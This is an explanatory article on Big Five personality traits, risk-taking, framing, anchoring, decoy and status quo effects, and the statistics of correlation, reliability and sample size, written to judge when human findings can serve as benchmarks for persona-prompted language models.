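# Personality, risk-taking, decoy effects and status quo bias in people, as a benchmark for language models

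## The traits, the choice effects and the comparison with language models

Psychologists describe personality with a small number of broad traits, and they have catalogued many ways in which irrelevant features of a situation sway people's choices. Researchers who study language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now borrow from both lines of work. They give a model a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as someone with given traits, and measure its choices. They then judge whether those choices are human-like by comparing them with a finding about people, called the human benchmark.

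In *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, He and Liu (2025) prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to be extraverted and had it choose between two phones. Phone A has plenty of memory and a weak battery, and Phone B has the reverse. Another version of the task adds a decoy, Phone C, with the same memory as A and an even weaker battery. Across this and similar choices, including hiring, the extraverted GPT-4o picked the option in A's position 29.6% of the time without the decoy and 34.8% with it, a rise of 5.2 percentage points. With no persona, the rise was 3.6 points, from 33.5% to 37.1%. He and Liu compared this with research suggesting that extraverted people respond more strongly to such decoys, and judged the patterns similar. Assessing that judgement requires knowing what psychologists mean by "extraverted" and what human evidence would bear on it.

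### The Big Five traits and their facets

Extraversion is one of the Big Five, the most widely used set of personality traits. Vicentini, Raccanello and Burro (2025), in *Self‐Report Questionnaires to Measure Big Five Personality Traits in Children and Adolescents*, trace the model to two traditions. One group of researchers searched the vocabularies of many languages for words that describe people, on the theory that people will have named the important differences between them. Another group analysed existing personality questionnaires using factor analysis, a technique for finding questions whose answers rise and fall together. Both arrived at roughly the same five dimensions. Each dimension is a scale, so "an extravert" means someone towards the high end of extraversion.

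Each trait contains narrower components called facets. The table follows the scheme in Soto and John's *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* (2017) and takes its sample questions from EMERGE's *Big Five Inventory-2*, an online copy of the questionnaire. Soto and John call neuroticism "negative emotionality" and openness "open-mindedness", but the older names are still more common.

| Trait | What a high score describes | Facets | Item that raises the score | Item that lowers it |
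|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Interest in ideas, art and invention | Intellectual curiosity, aesthetic sensitivity, creative imagination | "Is curious about many different things" | "Has few artistic interests" |
| Conscientiousness | Order, hard work and meeting one's obligations | Organization, productiveness, responsibility | "Is dependable, steady" | "Tends to be lazy" |
| Extraversion | Seeking company, speaking up, high energy | Sociability, assertiveness, energy level | "Is outgoing, sociable" | "Tends to be quiet" |
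| Agreeableness | Concern for others, courtesy, belief in their good intentions | Compassion, respectfulness, trust | "Has a forgiving nature" | "Starts arguments with others" |
| Neuroticism | Frequent and strong negative emotions | Anxiety, depression, emotional volatility | "Worries a lot" | "Is relaxed, handles stress well" |

The questionnaire has 60 items, twelve for each trait and four for each facet. Respondents rate each item from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Half the items on every scale are worded so that agreement indicates a lower level of the trait, and the scorer reverses those answers before averaging, turning a 2 into a 4 and a 5 into a 1. Some people agree with nearly everything, and this stops that habit from inflating their scores. Someone who answers 4 to all twelve extraversion items scores 3, the midpoint, because six of the 4s become 2s. Without reverse-worded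 items, the same answers would average a fairly extraverted 4.

Soto and John describe a trade-off between traits and facets. A broad trait predicts many behaviours weakly, while a facet predicts the behaviours closest to it more accurately. Someone who is tidy but misses deadlines can get the same conscientiousness score as someone who is messy but meets them. A study that finds risk-takers low in responsibility therefore doesn't show that they are untidy, and the link may be weaker or absent for conscientiousness as a whole. Some risk studies instead use HEXACO, an alternative model that has honesty-humility as a sixth trait.

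### Risk preference, loss aversion and framing

Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018) point out in *Risk Preference* that psychologists and economists use the term slightly differently. Psychologists usually mean an inclination towards activities that are rewarding but could go badly, such as drug use. Economists more often mean an inclination towards options whose payoffs vary more, whether those payoffs are gains or losses. For example, someone who prefers a coin toss that costs 100 or nothing to a certain loss of 50 takes a risk in the economist's sense, even though the toss offers no reward.

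Risk propensity and risk aversion are also usually measured differently. Questionnaires measure risk propensity, a person's self-reported general tendency to take risks, by asking people to rate how willing they are to take risks or how likely they would be to go white-water rafting at high water. Gambling tasks measure risk aversion by having people choose between payoffs. For example, a coin toss that pays 100 or nothing is worth 50 on average. A person who values it as much as a sure 40 has a certainty equivalent of 40, and is risk averse because 40 is below 50. A certainty equivalent of 60 would make them risk seeking.

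Loss aversion means that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2022), in *Three theories of choice and their psychology of losses*, trace part of the long dispute over loss aversion to its confusion with risk aversion, and the experiments they recount show how the two differ. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered 95 people a sure gain of 3,000 or an 80% chance of 4,000. The gamble is worth 3,200 on average, yet 80% took the sure sum, which shows risk aversion in a choice that involved no losses. When the same amounts were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to losing 3,000 for certain, so most participants were now seeking risk. Loss aversion applies to gambles that mix gains with losses. In a later experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked how large a win would make people willing to toss a coin that might lose them 25, and people wanted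 more than twice that amount.

Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of such choices, represents the asymmetry with a multiplier. Their 1992 estimates give a gain of x a value of x^0.88 and a loss of x a value of −2.25 × x^0.88. Gaining 100 therefore adds about 58 units of value, and losing 100 subtracts about 129.

Turning down an even bet doesn't prove loss aversion. Lejarraga and Hertwig give the example of a man with 1,000 euros who values his total wealth by its square root and gives losses no special weight. Winning 100 euros would add 1.54 units of value and losing 100 would remove 1.62, so he refuses the bet out of ordinary risk aversion. Researchers need several kinds of gamble and a fitted model to separate the two explanations. They also disagree about how general loss aversion is. Lejarraga and Hertwig cite a review in which only four of 24 studies with equal chances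 of winning and losing the same amount found it.

A framing effect is a change in choice when only the description changes. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, a disease threatens 600 people. About 75% of participants preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody. When the same programmes were described as 400 certain deaths or a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die, about 75% preferred the gamble. People often confuse this with the similar result for the 3,000 and 4,000, which is not a framing effect because winning 3,000 and losing 3,000 are different outcomes. In the disease example the outcomes are the same, since 400 of the 600 people die if 200 are saved.

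For this reason, the labels that model studies give their measures need checking. He and Liu's "risk aversion" score is the gap between a model's risky choices under loss wording and under gain wording. A model that always gambled and a model that never did would both score zero.

### Anchoring, decoys and the status quo

The anchoring effect is the pull of a previously considered number on a later estimate. Suppose researchers ask one group whether a river is longer than 500 km, ask another group whether it is longer than 5,000 km, and then have everyone estimate the length. If the groups' average estimates are 1,400 km and 2,600 km, the anchoring effect is 1,200 km. (These figures are invented, as are the shares of people in the next two examples.)

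To illustrate the decoy effect, suppose Phone A has 12 GB of memory and a 4,000 mAh battery, Phone B has 4 GB and 6,000 mAh, and both cost $800. Phone C has 12 GB and 3,500 mAh, and costs $850. C is clearly worse than A, because it has the same memory, a smaller battery and a higher price. It is not clearly worse than B, because it has three times the memory. This asymmetry makes C a decoy, with A as its target and B as the competitor. Adding an option that hardly anyone wants should, if anything, take a few customers away from A. If instead 40 of 100 shoppers choose A when offered only A and B, and 48 of another 100 choose A when C is also offered, the decoy effect is 8 percentage points.

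Status quo bias is choosing an option more often because it is the existing state or the default. Suppose 50 of 100 employees pick pension fund X when two funds are presented as equals, and 65 of 100 pick it when they are already in X. The bias is 15 percentage points if employees were assigned to X at random. Otherwise, the extra 15 may be people who chose X earlier because they liked it and still do. Loss aversion is one proposed explanation. Leaving X means losing its advantages and gaining those of the alternative, so people who weigh losses more heavily than gains tend to stay. Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, list status quo bias among the phenomena to which researchers extended loss aversion. The bias could be real even if loss aversion is not its cause.

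### Standard deviation, correlation and variance explained

Findings about traits are reported in statistical units, which are easier to follow with real data. Føllesdal and Soto (2022) collected two samples for *The Norwegian Adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2*. In the second, 409 people had a mean extraversion score of 3.57 on the five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.66. The standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the mean. It is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, here about 0.44. If scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the mean, here between 2.91 and 4.23.

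Psychologists also express differences between groups in standard deviations, a measure called Cohen's d, so that they can compare differences measured on different scales. If individual guesses about the river had a standard deviation of 1,500 km, the 1,200 km gap between the groups would be a d of 0.8.

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two scores go together across people. It runs from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. Extraversion and openness correlated at 0.30 in the Norwegian sample. People one standard deviation above the mean in extraversion therefore scored, on average, about 0.30 standard deviations above the mean in openness, or roughly 3.7 compared with an average of 3.5.

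Squaring a correlation gives the variance explained, which is the share of the differences in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. For extraversion and openness, it is 0.09, or 9%. Guessing someone's openness from their extraversion would typically be off by about 0.68 points, compared with 0.71 for guessing the average every time. The word "explained" does not imply causation here. Squaring also increases the ratio between correlations. For example, Soto and John report that the item "Act as a leader" correlates 0.39 with extraversion and 0.25 with conscientiousness, so it shares 15% of its variance with extraversion and 6% with conscientiousness, a more than twofold difference.

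### Average effects and trait correlations

A human benchmark can be an average effect, such as whether adding Phone C moves shoppers as a group towards Phone A, or a trait correlation, such as whether shoppers high in extraversion shift more than shoppers low in it. For risk, researchers can correlate the trait with the behaviour itself, simply by comparing extraversion scores with willingness to take risks. For anchoring, decoys and status quo bias, they have to correlate it with susceptibility, which is much harder to observe because a shopper who buys Phone A with C on the shelf might have bought it anyway.

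Neither kind of finding implies the other, as three invented cases show. In the first, the decoy raises A's share from 40% to 50% among both extraverts and introverts. The average effect is 10 points, and it doesn't depend on extraversion. In the second, the decoy raises A's share from 40% to 50% among extraverts and lowers it from 40% to 30% among introverts. With equal numbers of each, the average effect is zero, even though the decoy's effect depends strongly on extraversion. In the third, the decoy raises A's share from 60% to 70% among extraverts and from 40% to 50% among introverts. Extraversion then predicts which phone people prefer, but not how much the decoy affects their choice.

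A very dependable average effect can be a poor candidate for correlating with a personality trait, as *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) explains. Experimenters prefer effects that nearly everyone shows to a similar degree, because variation between people is noise in their calculations, but a researcher who wants to rank people needs that variation. The Stroop effect, the delay in naming a word's ink colour when the word spells a different colour, reappeared in every attempt of a large replication project that the paper cites. If everybody slows down by nearly the same amount, extraversion has little to correlate with, and measurement error obscures the small differences that exist. The scores then have low reliability, meaning that only a small share of their variation reflects stable differences between people. Repeated replications of the decoy effect would therefore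 not show whether it is related to extraversion.

Lee Cronbach told the American Psychological Association in 1957 that psychology ran in two streams, one manipulating situations and the other correlating differences between people. Mata and colleagues find the split still visible six decades later, perhaps most of all in research on risk. To find out whether extraverts are more prone to decoys, researchers have to combine the two approaches, running the experiment and measuring personality in enough people to compare them.

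He and Liu report an average rise of 5.2 points under the extraverted persona, 1.6 points more than with no persona. The claim about extraversion depends on that 1.6-point difference. Only human data on how susceptibility varies with extraversion could confirm or contradict the difference. Such data would compare extraverted people with introverted ones, and a model with no persona is a doubtful substitute for an introverted person.

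## Working out what a human correlation predicts

A correlation between openness and risk-taking predicts how much more risk open people take than less open people, so the change in a language model's risk-taking under a high-openness prompt can be too small or too large. The direction alone is a poor benchmark, because any model that takes more risks under that prompt matches it, whether its answers barely change or move from one end of the scale to the other.

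### From a correlation to a prediction

*Is risk propensity unique from the big five factors of personality?* (Highhouse, Wang and Zhang, 2022) pooled 133 samples and estimated the correlation between openness and risk propensity at 0.30. That is 9% of the variance, but the gap between high and low scorers is easier to turn into an expectation about a model. People one standard deviation above the mean in openness and people one below it differ in risk propensity by 0.6 standard deviations on average, 0.30 on each side of the mean.

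Suppose a risk questionnaire runs from 0 to 10, with a human mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The prediction is then 5.6 for the open group and 4.4 for the other. A model that answers 9 under a high-openness prompt and 1 under a low-openness prompt has a gap of 8 points, or four standard deviations. Even a perfect correlation would only produce two. The model could be portraying people much further from the mean, but then whoever wrote the prompts has to specify how far. (Whether changing a prompt should work like swapping one person for another is a separate problem.)

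A correlation can also be read as the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher trait score also takes more risk. *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations* (Dunlap, 1994) extended an earlier measure for comparing two groups to this case. If both scores follow bell curves, the chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians. For r = 0.30, arcsin(r) is 0.305, and dividing by π gives 0.097, so the chance is about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. *Common language effect size for correlations* (Liu, Carlson and Kelley, 2019) uses the example of fathers' and sons' heights, which correlate at 0.40, so the taller of two fathers has the taller son 63% of the time.

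| | r = 0.10 | r = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 1% | 9% |
| Gap between people one standard deviation above and below the trait mean | 0.2 standard deviations | 0.6 standard deviations |
| Chance that the higher scorer of a random pair takes more risk | 53% | 60% |
| The same chance if one of the pair is one standard deviation above the mean and the other one below | 56% | 67% |

A correlation of 0.10 is too weak to notice by watching a few people, so a model whose personas show a large difference in behavior would be unlike people even if the difference were in the right direction.

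The prediction also needs a margin of error. If a correlation of 0.30 comes from 250 people, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.41, so the predicted gap is between about 0.37 and 0.82 standard deviations. A model passes if its gap falls within that range, as 0.5 does but 0.1 and 4 do not.

### How measurement error shrinks a correlation

Noise in a score, such as a misread question or a passing mood, spreads people out without bringing their scores any closer to the other measure, so it weakens the correlation. Hedge and colleagues give the formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

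observed r = true r × √(reliability of trait score × reliability of behaviour score)

The square root is needed because reliability is a share of variance, while correlations are scaled by standard deviations. If the reliability is 0.10, stable differences make up a tenth of the variance, so their standard deviation is √0.10, or about 0.32, times the total standard deviation.

If a trait questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80 and a susceptibility score has a reliability of 0.10, the product of the reliabilities is 0.08 and its square root is 0.283. A true correlation of 0.30 then gives an observed correlation of 0.30 × 0.283, or about 0.085, and the gap between high and low scorers drops from 0.6 standard deviations to 0.17. A reliability of 0.10 is very low but plausible, because Röseler, Weber and colleagues found an average correlation of only about 0.13 between people's scores on different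 anchoring questions (*Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, 2024).

Such a weak correlation takes a very large study to find. The power of a study is its chance of getting a statistically significant result if the relation is real, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, point out that this requires a true effect 2.8 standard errors from zero, where the standard error is the typical distance between a study's estimate and the truth. For correlations, the number of people needed is approximately

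3 + (2.8 / arctanh r)²

For small correlations, arctanh r is nearly the same as r, so halving the correlation roughly quadruples the sample needed. Detecting a correlation of 0.30 takes about 85 people, 0.10 takes about 780, and 0.085 takes roughly 1,100. A team that recruits 85 people to detect a correlation of 0.30, without allowing for the unreliable score, will most likely find no significant correlation.

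Adding questions can be much easier than adding people. If ten equally good questions each have a reliability of 0.10 and independent errors, their average has a reliability of (10 × 0.10) / (1 + 9 × 0.10), or 0.53. The observed correlation rises to 0.19 and the required sample falls to about 205. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* reports that reliability also improved with the number of trials in more than 250 people who worked through a battery of tasks over several days. Some scores may still need more than one session to become as stable as a trait.

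### The reliability paradox

A well-made experiment can still have low reliability. Suppose researchers give five people both high and low anchors for a set of river lengths, score each person by how far the high anchors raise their estimates, and repeat the test on another day. Each person's "stable shift" is the score they would get if there were no noise.

| Person | Stable shift (km) | Monday's score | Friday's score |
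|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1,180 | 1,150 | 1,230 |
| Ben | 1,190 | 1,250 | 1,165 |
| Cleo | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,150 |
| Dan | 1,210 | 1,150 | 1,185 |
| Eva | 1,220 | 1,250 | 1,270 |
| Average | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

The experiment shows anchoring very clearly, since everyone shifts by at least 1,150 km on both days and the average shift is identical. But it is nearly useless for ranking the five people. Ben ties for the most affected on Monday and is the second least affected on Friday, and the two days' scores correlate at only 0.10. Even if extraversion correlated perfectly with the stable shifts, rising in equal steps from Ana to Eva, its correlation with either day's scores would be only 0.32, the square root of 0.10, because the stable shifts are so close together.

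If the stable shifts were instead 400, 800, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000 km, with the same errors, the average would still be 1,200 km but the reliability would exceed 0.99. The average effect would be harder to detect, however, because Monday's average shift is 54 standard errors from zero in the first group and only 4 in the second.

Hedge and colleagues found real cases close to the first group when they tested students twice, three weeks apart, on seven well-known tasks. In one task, people respond faster to a large letter than to the small letters that make it up. This effect was about as large in the second session as in the first, yet its estimated reliability was zero. The same students also completed an impulsivity questionnaire, which had reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.91, so the students were not simply too alike or too careless to measure.

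The low reliability comes partly from subtraction. In the flanker task, people report which way an arrow points while the arrows around it point the same way or the opposite way. In the first group of students, reaction times in the two conditions had reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.66, but the difference between them, which is the flanker effect, had a reliability of 0.40. Subtracting removes stable differences between people in general speed but keeps the noise from both conditions. A score for susceptibility to anchors, decoys or defaults usually involves the same kind of comparison.

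Robust effects can still be reliable. Robustness depends on the sum of stable differences and noise, while reliability depends on their ratio, so neither can be inferred from the other (Krajcsi, 2026, *Reliability and statistical power*). Krajcsi also suspects that the literature overstates how often robust effects are unreliable, since the studies that demonstrate this often pick tasks scored by subtraction. Kucina, Wells and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, got reliable individual scores from under 100 trials per task by redesigning the flanker task and combining two others. Reliability therefore has to be measured in the right population. University students differ less from one another than people of the same age in general, so the same task may rank them less consistently.

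### Corrected and uncorrected correlations

Researchers who know the reliabilities can reverse the formula, dividing the observed 0.085 by 0.283 to recover the 0.30. This corrected correlation estimates how closely the underlying characteristics are related, while the uncorrected one describes how closely people's measured scores are related.

Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, often print the correlation corrected for measurement error as ρ and the uncorrected one as r, and the two are easy to confuse. Highhouse and colleagues use ρ for their 0.30. If that figure is corrected and both questionnaires have a reliability of 0.80, the scores themselves correlate at 0.24, and the predicted gap is 0.48 standard deviations instead of 0.6. The uncorrected figure is the right one for a comparison in raw questionnaire points, because the human standard deviation there includes measurement error.

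There is a good case for correcting for measurement error when combining studies. Wiernik and Dahlke (2020), in *Obtaining Unbiased Results in Meta-Analysis*, argue that ignoring it can distort both the average correlation and the apparent disagreement between studies. If two teams studied the same true correlation of 0.30, one using a behavioural score with a reliability of 0.80 and the other using one with a reliability of 0.10, they would tend to observe correlations of 0.24 and 0.085 respectively. A reader might wrongly conclude that the relation holds in only one of the two populations.

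But correction also magnifies chance error, so a large corrected correlation from a small study with an unreliable score deserves very little trust. With 100 people, an observed correlation has a standard error of about 0.10, and dividing by 0.283 turns that into 0.36. A corrected correlation of 0.30 would be compatible with anything from about −0.40 to a perfect 1. Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013), in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, recommend about 250 people for a stable estimate of an ordinary correlation of typical size. In the simulations in *At what sample size do latent variable correlations stabilize?* (2019), stable estimates of correlations free of measurement error required about 490 people.

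### Why small studies exaggerate and contradict each other

Suppose the correlation between a trait score and a susceptibility score is 0.085 in the whole population, and many teams test 100 people each. At that sample size, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 to be significant. Any significant correlation in the right direction is therefore more than double the true value. A team that measures exactly 0.085 has no significant finding to report. The exaggeration comes from selecting significant results. Noise in the scores has the opposite effect, pulling correlations towards zero on average.

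Each of these studies has only about a 13% chance of a significant result. If two teams each run one, there is a 75% chance that neither gets a significant result, a 23% chance that exactly one does, and less than a 2% chance that both do. Most significant results would therefore fail to replicate, even if the population stayed the same. Testing all five traits adds false positives. Even if none of the traits is related to the behaviour, about 23% of studies will produce at least one significant correlation, assuming the tests are independent, and the trait involved will often differ between studies.

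Even a large sample can be too small to answer a particular question. Gelman and Carlin re-examined a survey of 2,972 people which suggested that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child. Other research on birth ratios suggested that even 1 point would be a generous estimate of the difference. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from that survey would overstate it eightfold on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* disputes how useful such calculations are for judging studies and instead recommends the critical effect size, which is the smallest effect a study could have called significant. In the example above, that size is 0.20, and it leads to much the same warning.

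Personality research has many examples of small samples producing contradictory correlations. Schönbrodt and Perugini tracked the correlation between two questionnaire scales as people joined an online study, and it fell from 0.69 after 20 people to 0.26 after 274. Other correlations in the same data went from significant in one direction to significant in the other. Lauriola, Panno and colleagues (2014), in *Individual Differences in Risky Decision Making*, pooled 22 studies of a game in which players pump up a simulated balloon for money and lose the money if it bursts. Risk-taking correlated at 0.14 with sensation seeking and at 0.10 with impulsivity. The studies averaged 96 people, but reliably detecting a correlation of 0.14 takes about 400. Lauriola and colleagues attributed most of the inconsistency between studies to chance, and thought unreliable measurement mattered less.

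Unreported results are also common. *Emotion-related impulsivity and risky decision-making* reviews 51 studies and covers 195 effects, 105 of which the original publications had left out. The pooled relation was small, at 0.086.

### When to accept a human finding as a benchmark

A finding about traits should meet five conditions before anyone judges a model by it:

1. Researchers measured the trait and the behaviour directly, in the same people. Chains of plausible links won't do. If extraversion correlates at 0.30 with impulsivity, and impulsivity at 0.30 with susceptibility to decoys, the correlation between extraversion and susceptibility could still be anywhere from −0.82 to 1.
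2. The sample was large enough for the correlation that the researchers could expect to observe after measurement error. About 250 people is a sensible minimum for a stable estimate, and detecting a correlation of 0.10 takes about 780.
3. The behavioural score was reliable in that population, and the researchers reported the figure. If it was close to zero, a null result provides no benchmark at all, which is different from a benchmark of zero.
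4. Other researchers found the same trait, in the same direction, in new people, and reported every trait they tested.
5. The model will get the same task, with the same options and scoring. Bagaini et al. (2025) examined 358 measures of risk preference and found little agreement between them, so a correlation with a risk questionnaire is not a prediction about choices between gambles.

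## Setting the human benchmark for personality and self-reported risk-taking

The best human benchmark for personality and self-reported risk-taking is the meta-analysis by Highhouse and colleagues, which covers 69,125 people in 133 samples and draws on 6,644 correlations. Of the Big Five traits, openness had the strongest correlation with risk propensity, at 0.30. Together, the five traits explained 22% of the variance in risk propensity.

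*Are Risk Takers Happy?* (Zhang, Reeves and colleagues, 2026) lists the other four values. Each comes from roughly 55,000 people, so chance error is very small. The bigger uncertainties are which risks the questionnaires covered and how much similar wording inflates the correlations.

| Trait | Correlation with risk propensity | Weight with the other four traits held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.30 | 0.29 |
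| Extraversion | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Agreeableness | −0.16 | −0.25 |
| Neuroticism | −0.13 | −0.20 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.12 | −0.21 |

The right-hand column comes from fitting all five traits at once, using the correlations among traits reported in the same paper. Each weight is the number of standard deviations by which risk propensity changes when one trait rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. Extraversion matters less in this fit because extraverts also tend to be open (the two traits correlate at 0.43). Conscientiousness has a stronger negative weight because conscientious people tend to be calmer and more extraverted than average. Both of those traits go with more risk-taking, so they mask part of the negative relation between conscientiousness and risk-taking when the other traits aren't held constant.

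Which column to use depends on the persona prompt. The correlation of −0.12 is the right comparison if the prompt mentions only conscientiousness and the model also becomes calmer and more outgoing, as conscientious people tend to be. If the prompt also fixes the other four traits at average levels, the right comparison is the weight of −0.21.

The five traits together explain 22% of the variance in risk propensity, and openness alone explains 9%. People with identical scores on all five traits would still vary in risk propensity about 88% as much as people in general, since √(1 − 0.22) is 0.88. So if a model's answers about risk hardly vary once a prompt has set its Big Five traits, the model is unlike people, even if its average answer is right. Highhouse and colleagues concluded that risk propensity is largely independent of the Big Five. Zhang, Reeves and Stark (2026) reached a similar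 conclusion in a meta-analysis of behaviour at work, where risk propensity helped predict both creativity and disregard for safety rules after controlling for the Big Five.

The correlations probably include a correction for measurement error, since Highhouse and colleagues write theirs as ρ. Zhang, Reeves and colleagues write the openness figure as r, but in a table with correlations with well-being that they did correct.

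Raw questionnaire scores should therefore show somewhat weaker relations. In *Eliciting risk preferences*, Zhang, Howard and colleagues surveyed 434 adults twice, four weeks apart. Their Big Five scales had reliabilities between 0.74 and 0.86. The General Risk Propensity Scale (GRiPS), eight items such as "Taking risks makes life more fun", had a reliability of 0.93. Answers to the General Risk Question, a single item on which people rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, correlated at 0.70 between the two surveys. With a trait reliability of 0.80, a corrected correlation of 0.30 would be roughly 0.26 in raw scores for the GRiPS and 0.22 for the single question.

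### Extraversion and openness

The usual explanation for the link between extraversion and risk-taking is that extraverts react more strongly to rewards, so the possible gain from a risk attracts them more. De-Juan-Ripoll, Chicchi Giglioli and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do We Take Risks?*, also describe extraversion as a general need for stimulation.

Extraversion is the trait most consistently linked to risk-taking. *Personality traits of high-risk sport participants* (McEwan, Boudreau and colleagues, 2019) combined 149 effects from 39 articles that compared people in high-risk sports with people in low-risk sports or none. The high-risk group was more extraverted. The usual explanation is that extraverts are more sensitive to reward, but the two groups did not differ significantly in reward sensitivity. The high-risk group was less sensitive to punishment, so in these sports a weaker reaction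 to possible harm may matter more than a stronger attraction to the gain.

Extraversion is also related to financial risk-taking. Among the 357 people in *Risky reflections* (2025), extraverts reported taking more risks and were more likely to invest in the stock market. For *Risk-taking attitudes and behaviors in the Norwegian population* (2020), Breivik, Sand and Sookermany interviewed 1,000 people by telephone about eight kinds of risk, from physical to political. High extraversion and high openness both predicted being in the top quarter for total risk-taking. However, only 4% of the people they contacted completed the 18-minute interview, and those who did may be unusually outgoing.

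Open people are proposed to take more risks because they like novelty and tolerate uncertainty. If so, they should take more only of the risks that offer something new, such as moving to a distant city. Riding a motorcycle without a helmet offers little novelty, so openness should not make it more likely.

Weller and Tikir (2011), in *Predicting domain‐specific risk taking with the HEXACO personality structure*, found roughly that pattern. They examined how the six HEXACO traits related to risk-taking in four domains, and also had people judge how risky and how beneficial each activity was. Openness was associated with more social and recreational risk-taking, and with seeing greater benefits in those activities. They reported no such link for health, safety or ethical risks.

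McEwan and colleagues found no significant difference in openness between people who do high-risk sports and people who don't, although such sports would be expected to attract open people. Open people may be more willing to say they would try white-water rafting than to take it up as a hobby. Openness has the largest correlation in the meta-analysis, but the evidence for it is less consistent than the evidence for extraversion.

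### Conscientiousness and agreeableness

Weller and Tikir found that conscientious people saw less benefit in risky activities in every domain they studied. Conscientious people may therefore take fewer risks because they are less tempted, rather than because they plan ahead and control their impulses.

The correlation is nevertheless the smallest of the five, and one facet seems to account for much of it. Joseph and Zhang (2021), in *Personality Profile of Risk Takers*, measured Big Five facets and risk-taking in two samples totalling 764 people. They used the GRiPS and the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking Scale (DOSPERT), on which people rate how likely they are to do 30 risky things. Extraversion and agreeableness were the main predictors among the whole traits, but at the facet level, responsibility accounted for most of the variance that the Big Five explained on both questionnaires.

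The human finding is therefore reasonably strong for a persona prompt that makes a model dependable, but the −0.12 may overstate the change to expect from a prompt that makes it tidy and hard-working.

In a conference poster, *At the Intersection of Risk*, Sanford, Santiago and colleagues (2025) examined an even narrower trait, cautiousness, which combines high conscientiousness and low extraversion. It was more strongly related to scores on risk-taking questionnaires than the other traits they examined. But cautiousness is so nearly the opposite of risk-taking that it is hard to learn much from this result.

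For agreeableness, Zhang, Reeves and colleagues point out that taking risks often means defying other people's expectations, which disagreeable people mind less. Agreeable people may also avoid some risks because they could hurt others. One ethical item on the DOSPERT is revealing a friend's secret, where much of the possible harm falls on the friend. People who say they would never do it may be concerned for the friend rather than particularly averse to risk. Weller and Tikir's findings fit this explanation, since people low in honesty-humility, a HEXACO trait missing from the Big Five, took more ethical risks and more health and safety risks. McEwan and colleagues found no significant difference in agreeableness among athletes, who mostly endanger themselves.

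### Neuroticism

Neuroticism has a correlation of −0.13 with risk-taking, which is an average over components whose correlations have opposite signs. In their review *Personality and risk*, Lauriola and Weller (2018) found that anxious people and worriers take fewer risks, while angry or depressed people take more. Anxiety draws attention to danger, so people avoid the risk. Angry or depressed people may have less control over their impulses or care less about the consequences.

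A researcher who looks only at the total neuroticism score could conclude that neuroticism is unrelated to risk-taking even when its facets predict it. In an invented example, the three neuroticism facets in the BFI-2 (anxiety, depression and emotional volatility) correlate with risk-taking at −0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and with each other at 0.60. The total score then correlates with risk-taking at only −0.04 and explains 0.2% of the variance, while the three facets, entered as separate predictors in one regression, explain 18%.

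The human benchmark is weak for a prompt that just calls the model "neurotic", because risk-taking should fall if the model portrays a worrier, but a rise could be just as human-like if it portrays someone irritable.

The link between personality and risk-taking also depends on the kind of risk. De-Juan-Ripoll and colleagues cite research in which neurotic people took more health risks, apparently to relieve anxiety. Problem gambling is an even clearer exception to the usual pattern. Dudfield, Malouff and Meynadier (2022) pooled 20 samples with 32,222 people in *The Association between the Five-factor Model of Personality and Problem Gambling*, and neuroticism was the strongest correlate, at 0.31. Openness and extraversion also changed sign from the usual pattern, to −0.17 and −0.11, while conscientiousness and agreeableness stayed negative, at −0.28 and −0.22. Problem gambling probably reflects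 poor self-control and a need for relief more than a general willingness to take risks. A model prompted to behave like a problem gambler should not match the usual profile of a risk-taker.

### Risk-taking in different parts of life

Personality researchers disagree about whether people have a general tendency to take risks. Lauriola and Weller concluded that the idea of a single risk-taking trait is misleading. They found that thrill-seeking mattered most for recreational and social risks, and impulsivity for ethical, health, gambling and financial ones. Zhang, Reeves and colleagues, however, describe a growing consensus in favour of a stable general trait.

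The data are consistent with a general tendency to take risks, but a fairly loose one. In the Norwegian interviews, almost all of the eight kinds of risk-taking correlated positively with one another, at low to moderate levels. Zhang, Howard and colleagues found that answers to the General Risk Question correlated with the DOSPERT's recreational (0.52), financial (0.46), health (0.36), social (0.33) and ethical (0.27) scores. When people judge whether they are risk-takers in general, they seem to think more about sport and money than about lying or smoking.

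Nicholson, Soane and colleagues (2005), in *Personality and domain specific risk taking*, developed another questionnaire for self-reported risk-taking. People report how often they take risks now, and how often they did in the past, in recreation, health, career, finance, safety and social life. Among 2,041 people, those with high overall scores were more extraverted and open, and less neurotic, agreeable and conscientious. The later meta-analysis found the same direction for all five traits. However, the health part is a poor guide to the rest. In the survey by Zhang, Howard and colleagues, its correlation with the General Risk Question was 0.07, which was not significant.

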